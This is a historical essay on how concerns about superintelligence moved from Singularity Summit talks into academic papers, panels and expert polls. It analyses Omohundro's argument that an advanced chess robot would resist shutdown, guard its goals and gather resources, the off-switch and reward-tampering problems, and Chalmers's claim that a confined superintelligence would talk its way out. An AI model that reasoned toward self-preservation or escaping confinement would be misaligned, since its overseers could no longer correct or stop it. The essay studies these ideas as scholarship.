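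AAAI's page on the panel has only the chairs' interim text, the slides from July and the newspaper article, with no later report. Springer reprinted the interim text in a 2012 academic collection as Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*.

### Who felt reassured

The newspaper headline, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", suggested nearly the opposite of the panel's conclusion. Fortnow thought the article read like bad science fiction. *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) first judged that the meeting didn't sound very interesting, but changed that verdict after its blogger read the terms of reference: "They're taking this seriously. I'm impressed." The post also records that the newspaper's reporter, John Markoff, had learned about Good from Horvitz. Horvitz, the AAAI's president, had therefore told him the history of an idea that Horvitz's own panel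 would doubt in print a month later.

Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University told Markoff that he went to Asilomar thinking Joy and Kurzweil were "far off in their predictions". The meeting made him want to speak out, especially about the vast amounts of data that companies and others were collecting on people's lives. That was a concern about privacy, and his remark does not show that he had come to expect superhuman machines.

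Bill Hibbard, who had complained that the first Summit lacked a case for regulation, objected to the panel's reassurance. Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, grouped the AAAI panel with Kurzweil because both told the public not to be afraid. Horvitz and Selman, by contrast, had counted Kurzweil among the radicals who frightened people. Hibbard was willing to suppose that humans would keep control of the machines, but he worried that the machines would serve only some humans, bringing mass unemployment, robot armies for dictators and a class system based on how large a brain a person could afford. The panel's main reassurance did not address this worry, and he wanted regulations and treaties.

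### Selman's explanation in 2015

By 2013 AI researchers were discussing the subject on a panel with at least one outsider. In *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, Bryson (2013) described a 90-minute session she took part in, called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" Stuart Russell of Berkeley chaired it, and the other speakers were Thrun, the former AAAI president Henry Kautz and Anders Sandberg of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, the group most closely associated with existential risk. About half the time went to discussion, which she remembered as "intense but cordial". The AAAI panel had presented its doubts at the same conference four years earlier.

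In January 2015, at an invitation-only meeting in Puerto Rico, Selman gave his own explanation of the change. In his slides in *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled a general feeling in 2009 that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. Warnings had come "from outside AI", and panel members found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds.

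Selman's main reason was that machine perception had begun to work. For decades researchers had built programs for planning, reasoning and search on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world. His example was Stanley, the car Thrun had shown at the 2006 Summit, which Selman said had driven around "blind". Once machines could recognise what was in front of them, engineers could connect perception to those older techniques.

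Selman also credited deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to work well. He counted this as support for Moravec's view that AI mainly lacked faster hardware. Deep learning supplied part of the explanation missing from Joy's essay, because a network can learn from data what programmers had failed to write by hand. Selman admitted that the field had not predicted this advance and that many researchers had abandoned neural networks.

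The new evidence concerned timing, not the goals a superhuman machine would have. Omohundro's argument about self-preservation was no stronger or weaker in 2015 than in 2007. This suggests that many researchers had ignored the danger in 2009 mainly because capable machines seemed remote. But Selman gave no survey figures, and his audience had gathered because of its interest in AI's risks. His remark about outsiders also shows that who gave a warning had affected how the panel received it.

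He reported no consensus on what to do. A ban on lethal autonomous drones seemed achievable, but restricting the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, would be much harder. He preferred safeguards, including provable limits on a system's behaviour and separate AI modules to monitor it as it ran. The provable limits continued the 2009 request for verification. On his slide, he called the approach "Friendly AI by design" and put Russell's name beside it, but did not mention Yudkowsky, whose term it was.

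### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz thought the panel's questions were too large for a single study, so in early 2014 he proposed a century-long programme to Stanford, with a report every five years. Stanford accepted in June. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) listed 18 topics, among them "Loss of control of AI systems". Horvitz noted that scientists as well as science-fiction writers had raised this possibility. He asked how a dangerous superintelligence might arise and what research would help people understand or prevent it. The panel had answered the same questions in 2009 with general scepticism.

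But Horvitz did not endorse the claims of danger in the memo. He wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and that studies might reduce them by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible. Another topic was the risk that premature anxiety would slow useful research. He expected that delays in putting good technology to use would continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced. The memo is also better evidence of Horvitz's own views than of the profession's, since GeekWire reports that he and his wife Mary paid for the programme's endowment.

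Barbara Grosz of Harvard, a member of the 2009 panel, chaired the new programme's standing committee. Three of the committee's other six members, Horvitz, Mitchell and Alan Mackworth, had also served on the panel. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz's slides for the 2015 IJCAI conference, presented the panel's findings with a different emphasis. She wrote that the field had to pay attention to rising concerns about superintelligence, and she acknowledged "differences of opinion within AI community" about loss of control. Her version fits McAllester's email better than the interim report, which described scientists' overall comfort.

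The first full report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, appeared in September 2016, with Peter Stone of the University of Texas as chair. Five of its 17 authors had been on the 2009 panel, and another, Rodney Brooks, had opened the 2007 Summit. Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) concentrated on life in North American cities and left out military uses. They found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", reasoning that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own or was likely to do so soon. This was a better argument than any in the 2009 report, because it identified a condition that a dangerous machine would have to meet. The argument covered only the near future, as "imminent" implies.

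Two critics replied to the report in an article on the gotcha! website. The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico meeting, thought the report might have dismissed unforeseen technological shifts too quickly. Russell, who had just announced a research centre at Berkeley on AI compatible with human interests, agreed that there was no imminent threat but questioned whether the report was too optimistic. Horvitz and Selman had attributed such objections to futurists and novelists in 2009, but now one came from a prominent professor of computer science.

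Sheila McIlraith, another of the 2009 panellists, now chairs the programme's standing committee, according to AI100's website. Its third report came out on 10 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, names Michael Wooldridge of Oxford as chair of the 12 authors, who include Peter Norvig, another speaker from the 2007 Summit. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists among the report's main conclusions that cybersecurity has become a major area of risk, as the 2009 panel had feared, and that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". Smith does not specify whether loss of control is among them.

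## How conference talks became academic papers

The AAAI panel could study Good and Vinge in 2009 because both men had turned their talks into papers. The Summit's talks were harder for scholars to use. The Singularity Institute put videos online, but comments under *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* show that volunteers were still transcribing the 2009 talks two years later. Critics also need exactly worded premises, which a speaker with a few slides seldom supplies. Omohundro's 2007 talk and David Chalmers's 2009 talk are the clearest examples of Summit talks that became papers.

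### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro told his Singularity Summit audience on 9 September 2007 that he had already written a paper with the full argument and a mathematical appendix (Omohundro, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, 2007). The talk therefore publicised an existing manuscript as much as it led to a new one. He spoke on the same theme at Stanford on 24 October (Omohundro, *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, 2007). On 30 November he posted a shorter paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which came out the following February in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The AGI conferences were a new series for researchers who wanted to build machines with general abilities, when most of the profession worked on narrow tasks.

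The argument starts from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. A rational agent has a utility function *U*, which scores possible outcomes, and a set of probabilities *P*, which represents its beliefs. It takes the action with the highest expected utility, the average score of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

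Omohundro then had to explain why a machine built quite differently would come to behave like this. His answer was that inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. A bookmaker can take money from anyone whose beliefs about the odds are inconsistent. Evolution removes such flaws only in situations animals actually meet, and Omohundro recalled a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. A machine able to redesign itself could look for its flaws in advance and remove them, whatever its original design.

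Several tendencies follow for almost any goal, and he illustrated them with a robot that only wants to play chess.

- **Self-protection.** A robot that is switched off plays no chess. To put invented numbers on the example, suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if someone unplugs it. Cutting the chance of a shutdown by one percentage point is then worth ten games, so the robot will do it at any cost below ten games, although nobody programmed it to value survival.
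- **Keeping its goals.** The robot judges any proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now. If a book-loving machine let someone give it the aim of burning books, its future actions would score terribly by its present standard.
- **Protecting the measure of success.** If the robot's goal is a high number in its internal record of wins, it can simply raise the number without playing. Omohundro thought a designer could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the outside world.
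- **Gathering resources.** All computation and physical work needs space, time, matter and usable energy. More of them means more or better chess, and a goal about chess gives no weight to whoever had them before.

The argument depends on a machine being able to plan well enough to see these consequences and act on them, but not on it being conscious, feeling hatred or arriving by a particular date.

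The paper differed from the talk mainly in emphasis. On stage Omohundro had named four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. He said that creativity might lead machines towards music, love and poetry, and he ended by praising Bhutan for measuring its national happiness. The paper's abstract has no creativity drive. It treats protecting goals and protecting the measure of success as separate problems, whereas Omohundro's talk had put the safety of the utility function under self-preservation. He had mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and Kurzweil's forecast of ten to forty years in his opening minutes, but the abstract omits both. It begins with the idea that a machine with a harmless goal can still do harm, which an AI researcher could discuss without taking a position on the singularity.

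Omohundro presented the paper in Memphis on 3 March 2008, in a ten-minute talk at a workshop after the main conference. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, said that an ill-designed chess robot would behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He also listed three cases in which a machine might change its own goals. Its utility function might refer to itself in some odd way, or take up so much memory that deleting parts of it was worthwhile. The third case came from Carl Shulman, later a researcher at the Singularity Institute. A machine might give itself a desire for revenge, and show that it had done so, to deter attackers.

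Three AGI researchers, Pei Wang, Ben Goertzel and Stan Franklin, edited the proceedings. Goertzel was also director of research at the Singularity Institute, which had hosted the talk that became the paper. The paper's first readers already expected general AI. The proceedings gave scholars something to cite, but they are weak evidence that outside experts had accepted the argument.

### Objections to the drives

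Omohundro had expected listeners to ask how to design safer systems. Instead, he recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), some stood up red in the face and shouted that "economics doesn't describe intelligence". Others said that he was treating machines as people, or that his argument applied only to evolved or emotional creatures. He replied that a system with the goal of playing chess has a reason to stay on, whatever it is made of, because it can't play chess while it is off. This is a good answer to the charge of anthropomorphism because the argument doesn't use any human trait as a premise.

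The complaint about economics deserves more attention than he gave it. Omohundro had himself told the Summit that the rational agent of economics was a poor model of human behaviour. Burden and colleagues point out that people are generally intelligent without obviously maximising any utility function, and they leave open whether advanced AI would do so. Also, any behaviour maximises some utility function, if only one that scores highest when the system does exactly what it does, so consistency alone doesn't produce a drive to survive. The system must also have a goal that depends on the state of the world some way into the future. A robot built to win as many games as possible has such a goal, but a program that answers one question and stops may not.

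Some critics also misjudged the argument's scope. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, described Omohundro as writing about the kind of AI that already existed. His abstract covers only "sufficiently advanced" systems, and it defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The misreading is partly understandable, because in Memphis he had included every system discussed at the conference, once it became powerful enough.

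Designers could try to supply the counteracting goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible. Omohundro accepted that built-in limits might help, but expected constant pressure against them. Burden and colleagues retell Bostrom's example of a machine that must make exactly one million paperclips and then stop. It can never be certain of its count, so it has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for recounting. They also describe work by Nate Soares and colleagues on a machine with an off switch. If the machine places too little value on being switched off, it resists, and if it places too much, it manipulates people into pressing the switch. If it is indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks. These examples of idealised machines show that simple fixes can fail, but not that every fix must. Omohundro wrote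 in 2016 that he had seen no evidence that designing safe goals was extremely hard.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers, then at the Australian National University, was already famous for his work on consciousness when he spoke at the 2009 Summit. Discover's attendee reported that he admitted to being an outsider. *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (Wood, 2009) gives the fullest account of the talk. Chalmers divided Good's argument into steps and compared ways of building the machines. He thought direct programming "really hard" and favored simulated evolution, in which programs compete and change inside a virtual world. He recommended keeping the resulting minds in that world and letting in no information about people.

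The formal argument and an obvious objection to it therefore both existed before the paper. The blog post *David Chalmers* (2009), written by an attendee, called the argument's steps plausible except for the assumption that anyone or anything could build a mind above the human level.

Over the next year Chalmers presented the material to academic and military audiences, including at West Point, New York University and a consciousness conference in Tucson. By May, when he gave the Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010), the talk had the same title as the eventual paper. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) says the Summit's invitation spurred him to think further about the subject. He thanks Hofstadter and the AI researcher Drew McDermott for comments, but also Shulman and the Institute's president, Michael Vassar.

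The paper defines AI as artificial intelligence of at least human level, AI+ as more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as further above that person than the person is above a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI, before long and absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after and absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after and absent defeaters.
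4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long and absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to halt research. Chalmers did not count every possible obstacle as a defeater, since his conclusion would then be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

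He gave two arguments for expecting AI. The first was that the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second was that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers with foresight should be able to do so faster. Getting from AI to AI+ requires a method of creating intelligence that builders can improve. Ordinary reproduction doesn't qualify, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying brains more accurately doesn't qualify either, but programs and learning algorithms can usually be improved.

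The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++. This step requires what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the total never exceeds about 21 per cent. Yudkowsky had described the same threshold with his analogy of a nuclear chain reaction. Chalmers's evidence that machines would be above it was thin. He observed that Alan Turing was only somewhat more gifted than an average person but designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. Turing is a single case, and he worked among other gifted people, so his example can't settle how the returns to intelligence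 behave.

Chalmers also restated the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. The new version requires only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and another capacity that people care about and that rises with it. In this version, an explosion in programming ability might leave wisdom or happiness unchanged.

Chalmers warned, much as Salamon had at the Summit, that a powerful machine that valued scientific progress and was neutral about people could not be expected to keep them alive. He related this to a dispute between the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. A perfectly rational mind can have any values at all on Hume's view, but Kant's view is that full rationality brings morality with it, so an intelligence explosion might also be a morality explosion. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain.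 His footnote cites Omohundro's papers and the Institute's *Creating Friendly AI*, a web document that a philosophy journal would have been unlikely to print.

Chalmers was also blunter about confinement in the paper. Wood had understood him to recommend a "leakproof" virtual world as the safest route, although one of Wood's readers believed Chalmers had conceded that a truly sealed world would be pointless. In the paper, Chalmers argued that watching the machine already lets information out, and that a superintelligence that understood people could persuade them to release it: "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will". Vinge had reached the same conclusion in 1993. Chalmers kept the virtual world only as a precaution for early, weaker systems.

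The advantage of a philosopher's format, as Chalmers put it, was that "one can see just what opponents need to deny", though it supplied no new evidence that an intelligence explosion would happen. The format also let him drop the weakest part of the popular case, the forecasts based on faster hardware, which he rejected because he thought the bottleneck was software. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he put its chance before 2100 at over one-half.

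### The journal symposium

Uziel Awret (2012) recalls in *Introduction* that he and Chalmers agreed on the symposium at an "end of consciousness" party after the Tucson conference. Awret became guest editor of two special issues of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published the paper and welcomed controversy. He took invited and submitted commentaries, and Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, thanked the contributors for their 26 pieces.

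Of the 25 contributors Awret names, six had spoken at a Summit: Bostrom, Goertzel, Hanson, Kurzweil, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Most of the others came from outside that circle, and several disputed a particular premise. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denied that the brain works by computation. McDermott disputed the step from AI to AI+, arguing that neither hardware nor software can necessarily be improved steadily. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, disputed the next step, arguing that greater intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design. These disagreements are more useful than the Summit's exchanges about growth curves, because each critic identified a claim that later evidence could bear on.

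Shulman and Bostrom asked how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Any creature able to ask this must live on a planet where intelligence did evolve, so its evolution on Earth may be weak evidence about the difficulty. They looked for evidence in abilities that had evolved independently in several lineages, and concluded that human-level intelligence on an Earth-like planet was not exceedingly improbable.

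Other contributors wrote about their own interests. Daniel Dennett set the singularity aside and argued with Chalmers about consciousness. Shanahan (2012), an AI researcher at Imperial College London, asked how people could understand an AI+, given Wittgenstein's remark that they could not understand a talking lion. He took the term AI+ from Chalmers and cited Good, Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and Chalmers in one footnote. An extract from Chalmers's original paper soon appeared separately in *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014), but it was about moving human minds into computers, not about an intelligence explosion or its dangers.

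### Other routes into print

Yudkowsky published with an academic press without a degree or a conference paper. His chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. He had circulated a draft in 2006, so the chapter did not grow out of the Global Catastrophic Risks conference that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) held in Oxford in July 2008. Both the book and the conference presented AI to people who studied asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war.

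In the chapter, Yudkowsky distinguished a technical failure, in which a system does not do what its builders intended, from a philosophical one, in which they intended the wrong thing. He illustrated the technical kind with a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days. Bostrom edited the volume with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, and Rees wrote the foreword. Yudkowsky therefore benefited more from the standing of the publisher and the neighbouring chapters than from any AI researcher's approval. Chalmers, an early reader, cited him on proving that an AI would stay friendly.

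A programme committee reviewed papers for the 2011 AGI conference, held at Google in California, and Springer published them in a standard computer science series. Two of them returned to the problem that Omohundro had thought designers could avoid. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined an agent with a "delusion box", a device that lets it alter what it observes. They argued that an agent built to maximise its reward would use the box to give itself the maximum reward, while one built to gain knowledge would not. Daniel Dewey of the Singularity Institute proposed agents that are uncertain what they should value and learn it from evidence. Only a small group of specialists read these papers, but they contained definitions and equations that other researchers could correct.

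*Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 Springer volume, printed short replies after many of its chapters. It included a chapter by the physicist Theodore Modis called "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen" and one by Muehlhauser and Salamon of the Institute on the evidence for an intelligence explosion. The editors also reprinted the AAAI panel's 2009 interim report as a chapter by Horvitz and Selman and added two responses, so readers could compare the chairs' summary of opinion with a dissenting one. Itamar Arel, a machine learning researcher who had spoken at the 2009 Summit, thought the report reflected the field's disappointments. He named deep learning as a promising development and warned that dismissing human-level AI could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge was milder than he had been in 1993. He agreed with the panel about the value of software for collaboration and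 thought that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness".

FHI held its AGI Impacts conference in Oxford in December 2012, directly after that year's AGI conference, so that people who built such systems could meet people who worried about them. The philosopher Vincent Müller, who also surveyed attendees, edited a 2014 special issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* on the risks of general AI. Omohundro contributed a new version of his chess robot argument, adding that military and economic competition would lead people to build autonomous systems quickly. His claim had now appeared in a peer-reviewed AI journal, seven years after the Summit, though still in an issue devoted to the subject and under an editor who took it seriously.

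### The claims that stayed behind

| Claim | Its form in these publications |
|---|---|
| A singularity will come by a forecastable date | "Within centuries" in Chalmers; past forecasts became a subject of study |
| An intelligence explosion is possible | Premises and obstacles in Chalmers, with replies |
| Machines will resist shutdown and gather resources | Omohundro's paper, then formal models of agents |
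| A superhuman system with the wrong goals could end humanity | Yudkowsky's chapter and Chalmers on values |
| Nearer harms deserve study | The AAAI report, with no need of a Summit talk |
| Governments should restrict advanced AI | Mostly an option that authors rejected or set aside |

When conference talks became academic papers, academic authors did not defend Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity. In the AGI Impacts issue, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined famous AI predictions for errors. This change made the subject easier to defend, because scholars could study forecasts without making their own.

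The case for government restriction fared worst. Hughes had argued for it at the 2007 Summit, but his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* was about millennial beliefs. In the same book, Yudkowsky argued that no plan should depend on everyone's cooperation, because a single defector could ruin it. Chalmers mentioned legal and military prevention as a possible defeater, and reported the view at West Point that the United States would not attempt it for fear that a foreign power would get there first. Vinge had made the same argument in 1993. In the symposium, Goertzel came closest to proposing a restriction, with an "AI Nanny" that would watch over humanity and delay the singularity, but the enforcer would be a machine rather than a government.

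The authors' training may explain part of this. Philosophers and computer scientists could analyse an argument or design an agent, and few lawyers or political scientists attended the meetings. Even Hibbard, who wanted regulation, took a technical paper to the 2012 AGI conference. It was about designing agents to avoid unintended behaviour and won a prize from the Singularity Institute.

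## How polls of conference attendees came to be cited as expert opinion

Between 2008 and 2013, the organisers of several of these meetings also asked their audiences to put dates and probabilities on the claims. The polls gave later writers numbers they could attribute to a group of people. These were easier to cite than Chalmers's paper, which had given critics premises to attack.

Polls on the subject predate these conferences. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) summarises one that the British AI pioneer Donald Michie published in 1973, with answers from 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. Michie polled people who worked in or near the field, while the later organisers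 polled whoever came to their conference.

### The first three audiences

In July 2008 FHI circulated a questionnaire at its Global Catastrophic Risks conference in Oxford. Participants gave their best guess at the chance that various disasters would kill a million people, kill a billion people or cause human extinction before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008) reported medians of 10, 5 and 5 per cent respectively for superintelligent AI. For nuclear war the median fell from 10 per cent for a billion deaths to 1 per cent for extinction. Participants apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

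AI tied with molecular nanotechnology weapons as the most likely cause of extinction, ahead of engineered pandemics at 2 per cent. Few chemists would have ranked Drexler's technology so high, so the tie suggests an unusual audience. Sandberg and Bostrom gave no sample size or response rate. They also left out blank answers, although they recognised that some respondents might have meant zero, and omitting zeros can only raise a median or leave it unchanged. They advised readers to take the results with a grain of salt. The poll still gained some formal standing, since the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* page presents the summary as the institute's first research report.

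In the second poll, at the AGI conference in Washington in March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 attendees when AI would reach four milestones, including passing for human in conversation (the Turing test) and doing Nobel-quality science. Six of the 21 were doctoral students and one was a patent attorney. Nobody knows the response rate. The *AGI-09 Survey* summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, gives median dates for passing the Turing test of 2020 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for 50 per cent and 2075 for 90 per cent.

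The three researchers also asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first machine to pass the test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four people put the chance above 60 per cent in every case, and the others disagreed widely.

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel 2010), an article in *h+ Magazine*, concluded that expecting human-level AI soon "is not a fringe belief". It said its results broadly agreed with two earlier polls, but one of those polls suggests the opposite. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College attended by many prominent AI researchers, 41 per cent of voters thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent answered "never". "Every aspect" is a demanding standard, which may explain some of the gap. The other, an online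 poll by Bruce Klein of the Singularity Institute, drew 888 responses, mostly from optimists. The journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel 2011), asked only for "serious consideration" of the possibility of human-level AI soon.

FHI polled its own audience again on 16 January 2011, at the first Winter Intelligence conference. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41 per cent. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, and asked by what years the chance of its being developed would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Many participants gave high probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad consequences. Participants also estimated the probability that IBM's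 Watson computer would beat human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median estimate was 64.5 per cent. Watson won, but being mildly confident about one correct forecast is little evidence of the group's forecasting skill.

Sandberg, posting as Anders3, wrote in his blog post *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011) that a small study of a self-selected group "doesn't prove anything in particular". He noticed that the result fitted the AGI and Klein polls, and suggested that people who answer such surveys share a similar mental model. Müller and Bostrom later noted a significant overlap between the 2009 and 2011 groups. The agreement between these polls is therefore weak confirmation, since similar people, and sometimes the same people, answered them.

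### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried to reach beyond their own audiences. In 2012 and 2013 they invited about 550 people in four groups to fill in an online form:

- participants in Müller's 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki, many of them critical of claims that AI would progress easily;
- participants in the two AGI conferences at Oxford in December 2012;
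- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers;
- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to a Microsoft database.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" in their survey because these might have put some people off. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents estimated the years by which such a machine would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing, assuming no major disruption to science. They then estimated how soon superintelligence would follow, and assigned probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

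The dates and the chances of superintelligence below are medians, while the chances of an extremely bad outcome are means.

| Group | Replies / invited | Response rate | Share of replies | 50% date | 90% date | Superintelligence within 30 years | Extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki conference | 43 / 88 | 49% | 25% | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 / 111 | 65% | 42% | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 24% |
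| Greek association | 26 / 250 | 10% | 15% | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 / 100 | 29% | 17% | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 8% |
| Pooled | 170 / 549 | 31% | 100% | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 18% |

Conference attendees were 36 per cent of the people invited but sent 68 per cent of the replies. According to Müller and Bostrom, attendees replied more often because they knew who was writing to them, while most of the others probably did not. Müller and Bostrom also counted anyone who belonged to two groups once in each, so if any of those people replied, the 170 replies came from fewer than 170 people.

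The AGI attendees had the most influence on the pooled result. The pooled date for an even chance was 2040, the same as theirs and eight to ten years earlier than any other group's. The most-cited authors gave 2050, but their date for a 90 per cent chance was 2070, five years earlier than the pooled one, so they were not simply more sceptical about timing.

The most-cited authors differed more from the pooled sample on danger. On average, they gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 8 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in the pooled sample. Including the milder "on balance bad" outcome raises the pooled sample's probability that the development turns out badly to about one in three, the figure in Müller and Bostrom's abstract, and the most-cited authors' to 21 per cent.

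The 115 conference attendees who replied gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of about 22 per cent, while the other 55 respondents gave it about 7 per cent. A rough correction for this mix, weighting each group by the number of people invited instead of the number who replied, lowers the overall figure to about 12 per cent. This still assumes that the people who replied resembled the rest of their group. The most-cited group also had only 29 replies, so one person changing an answer from 0 to 100 per cent would raise its mean by more than three percentage points.

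Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions. Yet they called their paper a survey of expert opinion, and their conclusion attributes the pooled numbers to "the experts". Bostrom reprinted the pooled dates in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and warned that the samples were small and might not be representative. The table in AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* mistakenly gives the pooled dates as those of the most-cited authors, which hides the ten-year difference between the two sets of dates. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites Bostrom's book for the date that "the median expert" expected, although most of the pooled respondents had attended a conference that Müller or Bostrom helped to organise.

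*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists the survey among the major expert surveys. A preprint posted in August 2025, Müller and Bostrom (2025), *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, has the same abstract as the original paper and the same data from 2012 and 2013. A reader who saw only the 2025 date could mistake the results for recent opinion.

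### The people who did not answer

Müller and Bostrom knew that people who thought the idea was confused might not respond. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s and a keynote speaker at Thessaloniki, told them that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". He thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and that even writing the questions showed bias.

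They had tried to prevent this problem by asking people in the invitation to answer "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile. But they also wrote that the results would appear in a book subtitled *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so sceptics could tell what kind of project they would be helping.

Afterwards Müller and Bostrom chose 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from Thessaloniki and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by email to reply. Three did. The two from the most-cited group expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's average, and the one from Thessaloniki gave an even-chance date later than the group's median but earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom found "no support for the worry" that non-respondents expected later dates, though they admitted that the sample was too small for a confident judgement. The three who replied under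 pressure may also have differed from the 25 who still did not. The published comparison covers only dates, so it doesn't show whether non-respondents were less worried about catastrophe, the question on which the four groups had differed most.

### Experts and everyone else

Even a perfect sample of experts would be of limited use if experts can't forecast AI. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined this using a collection of published predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and those of past predictions that had already failed. More than a third of the forecasters put AI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were writing. Armstrong and Sotala thought the task unsuited to good expert judgement, because forecasters improve when they find out quickly whether they were right, and predictions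 about AI can take decades to check.

Published predictions aren't a random sample either, because people with something striking to say are more likely to publish. The economist Robin Hanson found another reason to doubt the dates when he asked AI researchers about past progress. According to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), they generally thought their own subfields had covered less than a tenth of the distance to human-level ability in the previous twenty years. At that pace, human-level AI would be more than a century away.

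Müller and Bostrom's respondents also had mixed success in choosing methods. Asked which approaches would contribute most, 48 per cent picked cognitive science and 40 per cent picked artificial neural networks, the basis of the deep learning that Selman would credit for the field's advances in 2015. This mainly makes the predicted dates less credible, however eminent the forecasters, and has little bearing on whether a superhuman machine would be dangerous.

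### From attendees to authors

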